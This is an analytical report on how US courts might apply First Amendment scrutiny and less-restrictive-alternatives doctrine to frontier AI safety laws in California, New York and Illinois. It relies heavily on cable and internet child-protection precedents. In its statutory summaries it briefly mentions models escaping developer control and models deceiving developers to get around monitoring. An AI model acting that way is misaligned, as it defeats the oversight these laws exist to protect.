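# Less Restrictive Alternatives and the Constitutionality of Frontier AI Safety Mandates

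## What frontier AI safety laws require and why speech law may apply to them

A frontier AI safety mandate is a law that imposes duties on developers of the most capable AI models in order to prevent catastrophic harm, such as mass deaths from a weapon that a model helped someone build. By July 2026, three US states had enacted one, and members of Congress were drafting their own. Although none of these laws looks much like censorship, a developer who objects to one of these duties has an obvious argument under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech, because the best-known AI models produce text. If a court takes that argument seriously, it will probably consider less restrictive alternatives, which are other measures that would serve the government's goal while burdening protected speech less. Whether the mandate survives may then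 depend on how well the government can explain why it did not simply rely on an alternative such as prosecuting people who misuse AI.

### The laws and bills, and where they stand

The state laws grew out of SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability before they began training a model, pay for annual independent audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Newsom wanted a law better grounded in evidence, and his veto led to an expert working group. On September 29, 2025, he signed a successor, SB 53, which has none of those provisions. It took effect on January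 1, 2026.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on condition that lawmakers would amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that most of the amendments bring the act into line with California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

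Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it goes significantly further than the other two laws by requiring a yearly audit from an independent third party. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to have a framework and submit to audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

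All three laws target a very small group of developers. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, but its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's law now uses the same revenue threshold. The law firm Akerman estimates that the Illinois law covers perhaps a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

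The laws also address a narrow set of harms. California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* has almost identical wording.

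Congress has enacted nothing comparable. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft, a text for comment before any formal introduction. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would impose duties similar to California's, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, and would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" state laws including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

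Some senators have discussed going much further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on talks between Republican Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would place a duty of care on developers and let the government block the release of certain models, but they had published no text as of September 14, 2026. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Thune was still working on an AI bill in October, while Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, issued separate principles that call for federal safety standards, continuous testing and independent audits. Those principles do not include legislative text either.

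### The duties, from light to heavy

The lightest duty is to publish a safety framework, a document that describes how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds), and the risks of models that the company uses only internally. The developer sets the thresholds itself. Developers must also publish a shorter transparency report with each new model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. These disclosure duties compel a company to speak, which itself burdens speech, although they keep nothing from the public.

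SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law firm Davis Polk reads New York's act as imposing the same duty. This is already a substantive duty, meaning a duty to do something or refrain from it, but it is an odd one because the developer writes the rules. A company that commits to little in its framework has little to comply with. It may even weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

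Developers must also report safety incidents. California gives them 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois allows 72 hours in the ordinary case. An incident can be reportable even if no one is injured, as when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. California exempts the reports from its public records law, so the duty mostly compels speech to officials.

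Illinois's audit requirement is more intrusive. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial tie to it and give that auditor access to all reasonably necessary material, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. Akerman, in an analysis written before the governor signed the bill, describes the shortage of auditors as a real problem because there are no broadly recognized certification standards for AI safety auditing yet. Under speech law, giving the auditor access to files is conduct, while having to publish the auditor's judgment of the developer's safety practices is compelled speech.

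A duty of care holds a company to a standard set by the state rather than to the company's own promises. SB 53 contains no such duty, only a legislative finding that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care". *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) describes the June 2024 version of SB 1047, which did contain one. It would have required a developer either to certify that it had reasonably excluded the possibility of certain extremely hazardous capabilities, such as enabling mass-casualty biological weapons, or to put precautions in place to stop users from exploiting them. The 2025 text of the RAISE Act, before the amendments, would have prohibited deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The senators' draft would require companies to design their products with the goal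 of preventing catastrophic risks.

The heaviest duty is pre-deployment approval, under which a developer may not release a model until an official body allows it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes such a scheme, using aircraft certification, drug approval and nuclear licensing as precedents, in which regulators would control training as well as release. The power in the Senate draft seems slightly milder. According to Reuters, the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. If that means a developer may release a model unless officials intervene, then official inaction would allow the release, whereas an approval system would make the developer wait. Without the text, nobody can be sure which system the senators intend.

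### Two levels of scrutiny

US courts treat a law that burdens speech as content-based if it applies because of the speech's subject or message, and as content-neutral if it applies regardless of what anyone says. Mark and Scher contrast a content-based ban on cannabis imagery in public service announcements with a content-neutral rule that keeps all public service announcements off local public television after 10 p.m.

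Content-based laws normally get strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in US speech law, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Content-neutral laws normally get intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. A law can pass intermediate scrutiny even if a milder option was available, though milder options are still relevant. Once a court accepts that a mandate burdens protected speech, the government must prove that the mandate passes whichever test applies.

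Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government orders or licensing schemes that stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher expect a court to treat an approval scheme for AI models as an administrative prior restraint, the kind that licensing creates. Such a restraint can survive if it comes with clear standards, prompt decisions, review by a judge, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal.

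It is hard to predict which level of scrutiny a safety mandate would get. Mark and Scher note that courts have frequently upheld restrictions on computer code as content-neutral because the restrictions target what the code does. But safety tests on a language model mostly consist of reading its output, and they see a real chance that a court would call a mandatory test content-based for that reason. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk gives some support to both classifications. It covers escaping a developer's control, which is something a model does, but also expert-level help with a weapon, which is mostly information on a particular subject. The statute makes content matter even more by excluding information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A challenger would surely quote that exclusion as proof that the law regulates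 models based on the content of their output, even though the exclusion is meant to narrow the law.

### Whether any of this is speech

All of this assumes that the First Amendment covers AI models, and lawyers disagree about that. Salib and colleagues think it mostly does not. They argue that no human writes a model's weights or can read them, so weights fail the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, which is whether someone intended a message that an audience would probably understand. They see little more reason to protect outputs, because a developer builds a chatbot to be able to say almost anything, including many things that neither the developer nor the user knows or believes. In their example, ChatGPT can correctly describe how the western corn rootworm mates, though OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing about it. If neither the engineers nor the user said it, it is hard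 to identify a human speaker whose freedom the law has restricted.

They agree that a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government would be unconstitutional, because AI systems are at least tools for human expression, and such tools get some protection. But they expect courts to review safety rules for these tools deferentially, often under intermediate scrutiny. They think SB 1047 would have survived that review, even if a developer had to shelve a model because it failed a required test. They compare this to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies.

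Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, takes nearly the opposite position. Barthold, who works at the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, argues first from the rights of the reader. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected American readers' right to receive foreign communist propaganda by striking down a law that let the post office withhold it unless the addressee sent in a card asking for it. On this reasoning, it doesn't matter whether a text has a human author, because the person who wants to read it is human. Barthold also argues that developers themselves are protected, because a company exercises editorial control when it chooses training data, sets objectives and shapes a model's guardrails. The Court recognized such control for social media feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). In his view, calling a chatbot a product does not help the regulator, since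 a book is a product too. He is especially scornful of a duty of care, which he calls "a duty to censor" when the product is speech.

Barthold concludes that most current proposals would fail strict scrutiny. But he examines bans on companion chatbots for minors, limits on medical or legal advice, and similar rules. He does not test SB 53 or laws like it, and he discusses the danger of a hostile superhuman AI only in a footnote, as too speculative to know what to do with. He also accepts that the state may regulate an AI company's cybersecurity, so even he, one of the firmest defenders of AI speech, would have little difficulty with a rule requiring developers to protect their weights from theft.

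The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether the First Amendment covers AI output. Salib and colleagues focus mostly on whether a human said it, while Barthold focuses mostly on whether people have a right to hear it, and both could be right. Salib and colleagues concede that listeners have rights in AI output but deny that those rights require strict scrutiny. The main dispute is therefore less about whether the First Amendment applies than about how strictly a court would review the laws if it does, and the Supreme Court has given no direct guidance on that question.

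Mark and Scher argue that training algorithms are probably protected expression, because engineers write them in readable languages such as Python and discuss them with one another, but that model weights probably are not. For weights, they rely on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s dispute over export licenses for encryption software in which a federal appeals court declined to treat object code (instructions that machines read and people do not) as speech. The decision is not binding today. They expect courts to protect outputs as the amplified speech of the person using the model, without granting the model any rights of its own. These distinctions would be of limited help to a regulator, because an order not to release a model restricts weights but also takes a tool of expression away from every would-be user.

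Courts have barely begun to address how speech law applies to AI. A federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with her lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were speech. The case then settled. In Colorado, xAI sued to block a 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, partly on speech grounds, and the federal government joined on xAI's side. The state repealed the law before it took effect, so that case will not determine whether the law was constitutional. Frontier safety laws may take longer to reach court, partly because some of the most likely plaintiffs support them. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and the opposition came from trade groups such as the Computer and Communications Industry Association.

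Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume a high level of speech protection and draft accordingly, which seems sensible. The rest of this report likewise assumes, for the sake of argument, that strict or intermediate scrutiny applies, and covers only whether a less restrictive measure would have achieved the same goal.

### Why each duty needs its own comparison

Speech law may apply differently to each duty in a statute. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a document, follow it, report incidents and refrain from misleading statements about risk, and each of these duties burdens speech differently, if at all. The available alternatives also differ. Disclosure looks like a natural, milder substitute for an approval system, and a developer challenging such a system would certainly propose it, but would need a different alternative when challenging a disclosure duty. The legal test may also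 vary by duty, since courts review some compelled disclosures of plain fact more leniently than they review restrictions on what a company may release.

The statutes are suited to this piecemeal treatment. Under SB 53's severability clause, if a court holds one provision invalid, the others remain in force as long as they can operate without it. A court could therefore strike the duty to publish a framework and still leave a developer bound to write one, follow it and report incidents to the state. The duties in Illinois depend more on each other. Auditors there check a developer against the act and the developer's own framework, so they would have much less to audit if a court struck the framework duty.

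## How strict scrutiny compares a law with its alternatives

The rules for comparing a law with its alternatives under strict scrutiny come mostly from cases about keeping pornography away from children. Although their subject is very different from biological weapons, a judge reviewing a frontier AI safety mandate would probably start with these cases because they set out who has to prove what and how strong the proof must be.

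### Who has to prove what

The usual wording of the test comes from *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), where the Supreme Court called a law's burden on adults unacceptable if less restrictive alternatives would be "at least as effective" in achieving the law's purpose (quoted in Peters 2017). The American Civil Liberties Union had challenged the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to knowingly send "indecent" messages online to anyone under 18 or to display "patently offensive" sexual material where minors could see it. The act applied to private individuals as well as businesses, and it covered email and chat rooms, where senders had no workable way to check a reader's age. The justices struck down the display provision unanimously and the ban on sending by 7 votes to 2 (Corn-Revere 2004).

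Under strict scrutiny, the challenger first names a plausible alternative, and does not have to offer evidence that it would work better than the law. The government must then prove that the alternative would be less effective. Showing that the alternative has flaws isn't enough, because the law probably has flaws too. Finally, the court decides on the record, meaning the evidence that the two sides put before the trial judge. If that evidence is missing or evenly balanced, the government loses.

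The Supreme Court has defended this arrangement by reasoning that someone must bear the risk of failing to persuade a court, and that in speech cases it should be the government rather than the citizen. Corn-Revere, a lawyer who approves of the approach, thinks it sets a high bar for future regulation. But the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Strict Scrutiny* lists two laws that survived: a ban on giving support, including training and expert advice, to terrorist groups, and a Florida rule against judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money. The first is the more encouraging precedent for an AI regulator because it also concerned help that could lead to mass violence.

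### Playboy and the option that few people used

*United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) concerned a law aimed at signal bleed on cable television. Cable companies scrambled Playboy's channels, and paying customers used a box to unscramble them. On many older systems the scrambling was imperfect, so pictures or sound sometimes reached homes that had not paid. In 1996 Congress responded with Section 505 of the Telecommunications Act, which required cable companies either to block sexually explicit channels completely or to show them only during hours when few children would be watching, which regulators set as 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.

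Better scrambling was expensive, so most companies (69% in one survey) showed the channels only at night. This cut off every home in the area from the channels for two-thirds of the day, including homes without children. Households had watched 30% to 50% of their adult programs before 10 p.m., so the loss to Playboy and its audience was substantial.

Playboy pointed to an alternative in the same act. Section 504 required a cable company to block any channel, free of charge, for any subscriber who asked. For 14 months, while a court order kept the government from enforcing Section 505, this opt-out was the only federal blocking rule in force. Fewer than 0.5% of subscribers used it. The government cited that figure as proof that the opt-out did not work.

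The trial court saw three possible explanations: blocking on request might be ineffective, for technical or other reasons; subscribers might not have known about it, because Section 504 did not require companies to tell them much; or signal bleed might have bothered far fewer families than Congress supposed. Only the first would have saved the law. The court found the first and third equally consistent with the evidence, and it could not tell whether subscribers had received enough notice. The Supreme Court held, by 5 votes to 4, that "the tie goes to free expression."

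The government had offered little evidence to break the tie. Its evidence of harm consisted of complaints from two city councillors, eighteen individuals, a US senator and the officials of one city, along with an expert's estimate that 39 million homes, with 29.5 million children, could receive signal bleed. Nobody had surveyed households to find out how many actually received it. Congress had added Section 505 on the floor without a hearing, so the legislative record was almost empty. When the government objected that the trial court had relied on a "hypothetical, enhanced" opt-out with better publicity, the majority answered that the government had to prove such an opt-out would fail, and that the court did not need to predict how well it would work.

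Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent disputed both points. He thought the problem was obviously real, since the cheapest scrambling method did not hide the sound at all and 75% of the cable operators in Playboy's own survey admitted they could not fully prevent bleed. He also argued that publicity would do little to make the opt-out more effective, because a parent still had to discover what a child was watching, reach the cable company and wait for a device that might not work.

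Breyer also argued that the alternative would fail whether many or few subscribers used it. If more than 6% asked for blocking, the cost of the devices would force Playboy off the air, which would not help free speech. If fewer did, the opt-out would protect few children. The majority replied that nothing in the record showed that so many people would ask, and that Playboy was willing to bear the cost. It conceded, though, that Playboy might be willing only because it expected the opt-out to fail. Breyer's argument seems stronger here, but he was asking the Court to infer something that the government should have proved at trial.

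### Ashcroft and the case for filters

After *Reno*, Congress tried again with the Child Online Protection Act (COPA) of 1998. COPA covered only commercial material on the World Wide Web that was "harmful to minors", a category modelled on the legal definition of obscenity. Violators faced a $50,000 fine and six months in prison, but a site had a defense if it asked visitors for a credit card, an adult access code or something similar. The ACLU sued on the day President Clinton signed the act, and a judge blocked it before it took effect.

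In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), five Supreme Court justices left in place an order blocking enforcement of the Child Online Protection Act (COPA) because the government had not shown that the law would protect children better than filtering software. Filters clearly burdened speech less. They block material on the recipient's end rather than at its source, so adults without children could read what they liked without identifying themselves, parents could switch the filter off, and publishers did not have to fear prison.

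The majority also thought filters might work better than COPA. One witness estimated that 40% of the harmful material came from abroad. The majority assumed that COPA would not keep children from that material, whereas a filter can block a page from anywhere. It added that American publishers could escape the law by moving overseas. Some minors had their own credit cards, which could get them past age checks. Filters could cover email and other parts of the internet outside the web. A commission that Congress had created in COPA also preferred filters, scoring their effectiveness at 7.4 when an internet provider ran them and 6.5 on a home computer, against 5.9 for adult identification services and 5.5 for credit card checks. The majority accepted that filters block some harmless pages and miss some harmful ones, but the government had offered no figures on how often this happened.

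The Court sent the COPA case back for a full trial and said that the government could still win. It wanted current evidence because the trial judge's findings dated from February 1999, and the number of internet hosts had since grown from about 37 million to 233 million. Congress had also passed two laws that might count as further alternatives, one banning misleading domain names and one creating a child-safe "Dot Kids" domain.

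The government prepared more thoroughly this time. It spent over a million dollars on a study of filters, according to *Statement of Chris Hansen on ACLU v. Mukasey*, by one of the ACLU's lawyers. The trial began in October 2006, and in March 2007 Judge Lowell Reed ruled against COPA again. He found that filters generally block about 95% of sexually explicit material. In tests by the government's own experts on pages from the most popular searches, AOL's filter performed best, blocking 98.7% of the explicit pages. It also blocked 19.6% of the innocent ones, although Reed distrusted that figure because the testers could not always set a filter to block only sexual material. On pages drawn at random from search engine indexes, AOL's filter blocked about 91% of the explicit pages, and the other filters blocked between 40% and 88%.

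The government had not shown how effective COPA itself would be. Reed doubted that prosecutors would enforce it widely. The Justice Department had warned Congress in 1998 that COPA could divert resources from more serious cases, and from 2000 to 2005 it had started fewer than 20 obscenity prosecutions that did not also involve child pornography or similar charges. An AI mandate would likewise get no credit for benefits that depend on enforcement nobody expects.

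The Third Circuit appeals court affirmed the decision in July 2008. The government stressed that only 54% of parents used filters. The court replied that this was 65% more than four years earlier, and that most parents who didn't use filters trusted their children. The government also defended COPA as a backup to filtering. The judges agreed with the challengers that if filters work at least as well as COPA, the government cannot prosecute people for violating it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on January 21, 2009, according to *ACLU v. Mukasey*, Media Coalition's timeline of the litigation, and COPA never took effect.

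The findings about filters were later disputed. In EPPC (2024), a brief supporting a Texas age-verification law, scholars from the Ethics and Public Policy Center argued that filters had not protected minors. The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, but it applied intermediate scrutiny, so it did not have to repeat the stricter comparison. Findings about web filters were suspect in 2004 because they were five years old, so a court might well distrust findings about AI models after only one or two years.

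### What to compare the law with

The justices in *Ashcroft* disagreed about how well filters worked and about which comparison the Court should make. The majority compared COPA alone with filters alone. It refused to start from existing conditions and ask whether COPA would add anything, because "[a]ny restriction on speech could be justified under that analysis."

Breyer, dissenting again, thought the Court should have compared a world with filters to a world with filters and COPA. Filters were already on sale when Congress passed COPA, and children were seeing pornography anyway. He reasoned that relying on filters therefore meant doing nothing new, which is always less restrictive than passing a law. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, agreed on this point in *Less restrictive but equally effective alternatives*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post about the ruling. Volokh reasoned that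 if the two measures together shield more children than filters alone, the law is necessary for that extra protection. Even careful parents rarely know whether the computers at their children's friends' houses have filters.

This can make a large difference, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that children would see harmful material 100 times without any safeguards, that filters alone would stop 60 of these exposures, and that the law alone would stop 40. Suppose also that the two work independently, so the law stops 40% of whatever the filters miss. The filters miss 40 exposures and the law stops 16 of those, so together they stop 76.

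| Comparison | Exposures stopped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The majority: the law alone against filters alone | 40 against 60 | Filters do better, so the law fails |
| Breyer and Volokh: filters alone against filters plus the law | 60 against 76 | Filters alone do worse, so they are not an equally effective alternative |

The majority's worry about the second comparison is fair. A nearly useless law that stopped only 1 exposure in 100 would still raise the total from 60 to 60.4, and so count as "necessary" for the extra 0.4. Breyer answered that a court must also weigh the burden on speech. He thought COPA's burden was modest because the law reached little beyond obscenity and required only proof of age from adults. Under his approach, the important question is often whether the added protection justifies the burden on speech, which is a more openly political judgment than deciding which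 measure works better.

Volokh thinks courts should make that judgment openly. He objects that the majority made it look as if the public could have full protection for speech without giving up any protection for children. He does not say that Breyer was right about the result. The added protection might be too small to justify the burden, or the law might make parents complacent about filters. In the example, if complacency cut the share of exposures that filters stop from 60% to a third, the law and the filters together would stop only 60 exposures, no more than filters did before the law. Volokh had already argued in 1996, in *Freedom of speech, permissible tailoring and transcending strict scrutiny*, that some speech restrictions should fall even though they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

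The majority also replied to Breyer that filters were not simply part of existing conditions, because Congress could do more to promote them. This suggests a third comparison, between better-promoted filters and the law combined with filters as they are. Better-promoted filters would win only if promotion raised their share from 60 to more than 76, the share that the combination achieves. The Department of Justice's *Mukasey v. ACLU* (2008), the government's unsuccessful request for Supreme Court review, made roughly this argument. It said that the lower courts had imagined every parent using a filter, when about half did not, and that the trial evidence showed that steps such as publishing product reviews would not change this. The third comparison seems the fairest, since it credits the alternative only with what the government could realistically achieve.

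All these figures depend on how much the measures overlap. If the law stopped only exposures that filters would also have stopped, adding it would prevent no additional exposures. If the law and the filters did not overlap, together they would stop all 100. A government defending a law as an addition to existing safeguards therefore needs evidence about the cases those safeguards miss, which an average success rate does not provide.

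For now, the majority's comparison binds lower courts applying strict scrutiny. The argument that a law adds an extra layer of protection lost in both 2004 and 2008, though a safety regulator will be tempted to use it to defend a mandate. It would be much safer to show that the mandate alone does more than the alternative alone. If the law in the example stopped 70 exposures instead of 40, it would win the majority's comparison by 70 to 60 and Breyer's by 88 to 60.

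### What makes an alternative count

Suppose a state requires developers to test each new frontier model before release for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and a developer challenges the law. A court applying strict scrutiny would have to decide which of the developer's proposed alternatives to take seriously.

An alternative must be available, but it can count even if no government has adopted it. The well-publicized opt-out in *Playboy* did not exist. In *Ashcroft*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted filters although Congress may not force parents to install them, because Congress could still encourage their use. A measure that appears after the challenged law passes may count too, as the Dot Kids domain might have. So a developer could propose a public testing service that companies use voluntarily, even if the state doesn't run one yet. But the alternative must be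 something the government could bring about with existing means. A proposal that researchers invent a perfectly reliable way to remove dangerous knowledge from a model would presumably not qualify.

A court measures an alternative's effectiveness against the law's purpose, so it matters how the state defines that purpose. In *Playboy*, the government had a strong interest in helping parents who objected to the channels, but the opt-out served that interest well. The government then argued that society has its own interest in protecting children whose parents do nothing, but the majority found this too weak to justify the restriction. If a state says its testing duty exists to inform developers about their own models, a voluntary service might do just as well. If the stated purpose is instead to ensure that no covered developer releases a model without looking for this danger, a voluntary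 service fails if even one developer declines to use it.

The state would also have to show that the tests usually detect a dangerous ability when a model has one. It should expect a version of the foreign website argument if dangerous models remain available from developers outside its reach. But filters did well in *Ashcroft* partly because the family that wanted protection controlled the software, and a stranger harmed by someone else's use of a model would not have that control.

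**Cost to the government.** Breyer warned in *Ashcroft* that almost any alternative would work if the government spent enough on it. For example, the government could give every family a free computer with a filter installed and hire federal employees to teach parents how to use it. He wrote that the Constitution does not require the government to disprove "magic solutions". The majority never said how much a government must be willing to spend, but its own examples, such as incentives for schools and libraries, were fairly modest. Judge Reed went further in 2007, suggesting that the government could subsidize filters for families who could not afford them and require internet providers to supply them.

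The safest reading is that an ordinary government program counts as a less restrictive alternative even if it costs money, unless it needs an unlimited budget. A developer could propose that the state hire experts and test every model at public expense. The state could answer with evidence on salaries, computing costs and the number of qualified people it could recruit. It could also argue that this alternative might burden developers more than doing the tests themselves if they had to hand over their models and wait for the results.

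Neither *Playboy* nor *Ashcroft* directly decided whether the government must show that each alternative is less effective than the law separately, or that all of them are less effective together. But the opt-out in *Playboy* combined blocking on request with better publicity, and the *Ashcroft* majority told the trial court to consider the two new domain laws as well as filters. The logic of the test also favors considering combinations, since a restriction is hardly necessary if two mild measures would together be as effective. Suppose a law stops 50 of 100 harms, and two milder measures, working independently, stop 30 and 40. Each measure is less effective than the law on its own, but together they stop 58 harms.

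Breyer's warning matters more if courts allow combinations of alternatives, because a lawyer can always add one more measure to the list. The precedents give little guidance on where to stop. Volokh has asked readers of The Volokh Conspiracy for examples of how courts treat alternatives that only partly serve an interest. In a 2022 case about a condemned prisoner's religious rights, Justice Brett Kavanaugh said it is difficult to judge whether less restrictive means could satisfy a compelling interest.

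A developer who challenged the testing duty would surely propose several alternatives together, perhaps voluntary testing, criminal penalties for misuse and liability for any harm. The state should therefore look for a gap that all of these measures share. If none of them would reach a developer who never checks for the danger, combining them would not close that gap, just as three filters that all miss the same website protect a child from it no better than one does.

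## What intermediate scrutiny drops and what it keeps

Intermediate scrutiny drops the rule that a law fails if a milder measure would work equally well, so a developer cannot defeat a content-neutral law just by naming such a measure. Courts still compare the law with milder alternatives, but less strictly. Massachusetts lost a case under this looser test in 2014 because it had barely used the milder tools it already had.

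### From draft cards to cable channels

The test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for knowingly destroying or mutilating a draft card. He had burned his card to protest the Vietnam War. The Court set four conditions for laws that regulate conduct and restrict speech only as a side effect, called an incidental burden. The government must have the power to pass the law, and the law must further an important interest. That interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression, and the restriction on speech must be no greater than is essential to the interest.

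A draft card proved that a man had registered, gave him the address of his draft board and reminded him to report a change of address. Burning the card defeated those purposes whatever message he intended, and a man who burned his card privately at home would also have broken the law. The Supreme Court distinguished the ban on burning draft cards from cases in which the government regulates conduct because it thinks the message is harmful. Its example was a California law that punished people for displaying a flag to show opposition to organized government.

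In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral rule about the time, place or manner of speech does not have to be the least restrictive option. New York City had required performers at an open-air bandshell in Central Park to use the city's sound equipment and technician, so that it could control the volume. A federal appeals court struck down the rule because the city could have limited the noise in ways that interfered less with the performers. It had read "no greater than is essential" as requiring the least restrictive means, which the phrase seems to do, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision.

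The Supreme Court's reason was mostly about who should decide. Quoting an earlier case about camping in parks, it wrote that judges have no authority to manage the parks in place of the parks department, and no special competence to judge how much protection parkland needs. The appeals court's alternatives showed only that it disagreed with the city about how much to control the volume, or how to do it.

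In *Ward*, the Court replaced the stricter reading with two requirements. The rule must serve a government interest that would be achieved less effectively without it, and it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A ban on handbills would fail the second requirement because it would suppress much speech that causes no litter, fraud or noise. New York's rule passed easily because the city's technician followed the performers' wishes about the sound mix. The Court also judged the rule by the overall problem, not its effect on one challenger. A careful developer therefore could not escape a testing duty by proving that its own models are harmless.

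*Ward*'s first requirement favors the government. A court compares the world with the law to the world without it, the comparison Justice Breyer wanted in *Ashcroft* and the majority refused to make. The law in the earlier filter example fails strict scrutiny but meets this requirement because it stops 16 exposures that filters miss.

The government still needs evidence. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations because it feared that the companies would otherwise drop the stations and ruin them. In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court sent the case back for more fact-finding. Four justices wrote that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law will relieve them directly and materially. After another 18 months, the record ran to tens of thousands of pages, and the Court upheld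 the law by 5 votes to 4 in *Turner Broadcasting System Inc. v. F.C.C* (1997).

The majority asked whether Congress had made a reasonable prediction from substantial evidence, not whether it was right, and acknowledged that the record could also support the opposite conclusion. Under strict scrutiny, a law fails when the evidence is evenly balanced, as in *Playboy*, but here such evidence was enough to uphold the law. The fit was also close. The Supreme Court noted that the law had put broadcast stations on 5,880 extra channels and that cable companies would drop most of them if they could, so the burden roughly matched the benefit.

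The cable companies proposed five alternatives. The Supreme Court said that it would not strike down a content-neutral law because another option was "marginally less intrusive", but it examined all five anyway:

- An older, narrower set of carriage rules would have covered only 14% of the stations that the new law added.
- A switch would have let viewers change between cable and an antenna. Only 11.7% of cable-connected sets had both the switch and an antenna, even after years of a government program to supply switches, and only 38% of households with a switch had ever used it.
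- The companies had not described their proposals for leased channels and for subsidies in enough detail to compare them with the law.
- Antitrust suits or complaints to regulators would have been too slow and expensive for small stations.

In *Turner*, low use of the switch was good evidence that it was no real substitute, whereas in *Playboy* the government could not use low demand to prove that the alternative had failed.

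### Massachusetts and the 35-foot line

The Supreme Court's *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) concerned the sidewalks outside abortion clinics. Massachusetts first regulated them in 2000. Within 18 feet of a clinic's entrance or driveway, nobody could come within six feet of another person to protest, counsel or offer a leaflet without that person's consent. Police found the rule hard to enforce. Captain William Evans of the Boston police compared the crowded zone to "a goalie's crease" and told legislators that his officers had made about five arrests at the Boston clinic. The few prosecutions had failed.

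In 2007 the state replaced the six-foot rule with a 35-foot zone that people could not enter during business hours. Evans had told legislators that a fixed zone would "make our job so much easier." The law exempted people entering or leaving the clinic, clinic staff, public employees on duty and pedestrians on their way somewhere else. A first offense could bring three months in prison.

Eleanor McCullen and the others who sued approached women quietly, without waving signs, offered leaflets and tried to talk them out of having abortions. At the Boston clinic, the zone kept them off a 56-foot stretch of sidewalk. McCullen often couldn't tell patients from passersby before they had crossed the painted line. Another counselor, Jean Zarrella, estimated having about 100 successful conversations before 2007 and none since.

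The majority classified the law as content-neutral because a person could break it by standing in the zone without speaking. All nine justices thought the law was unconstitutional, but they split sharply over the reasoning, according to *McCullen v. Coakley*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University. Justice Antonin Scalia, for example, thought the law's main purpose was to restrict speech against abortion.

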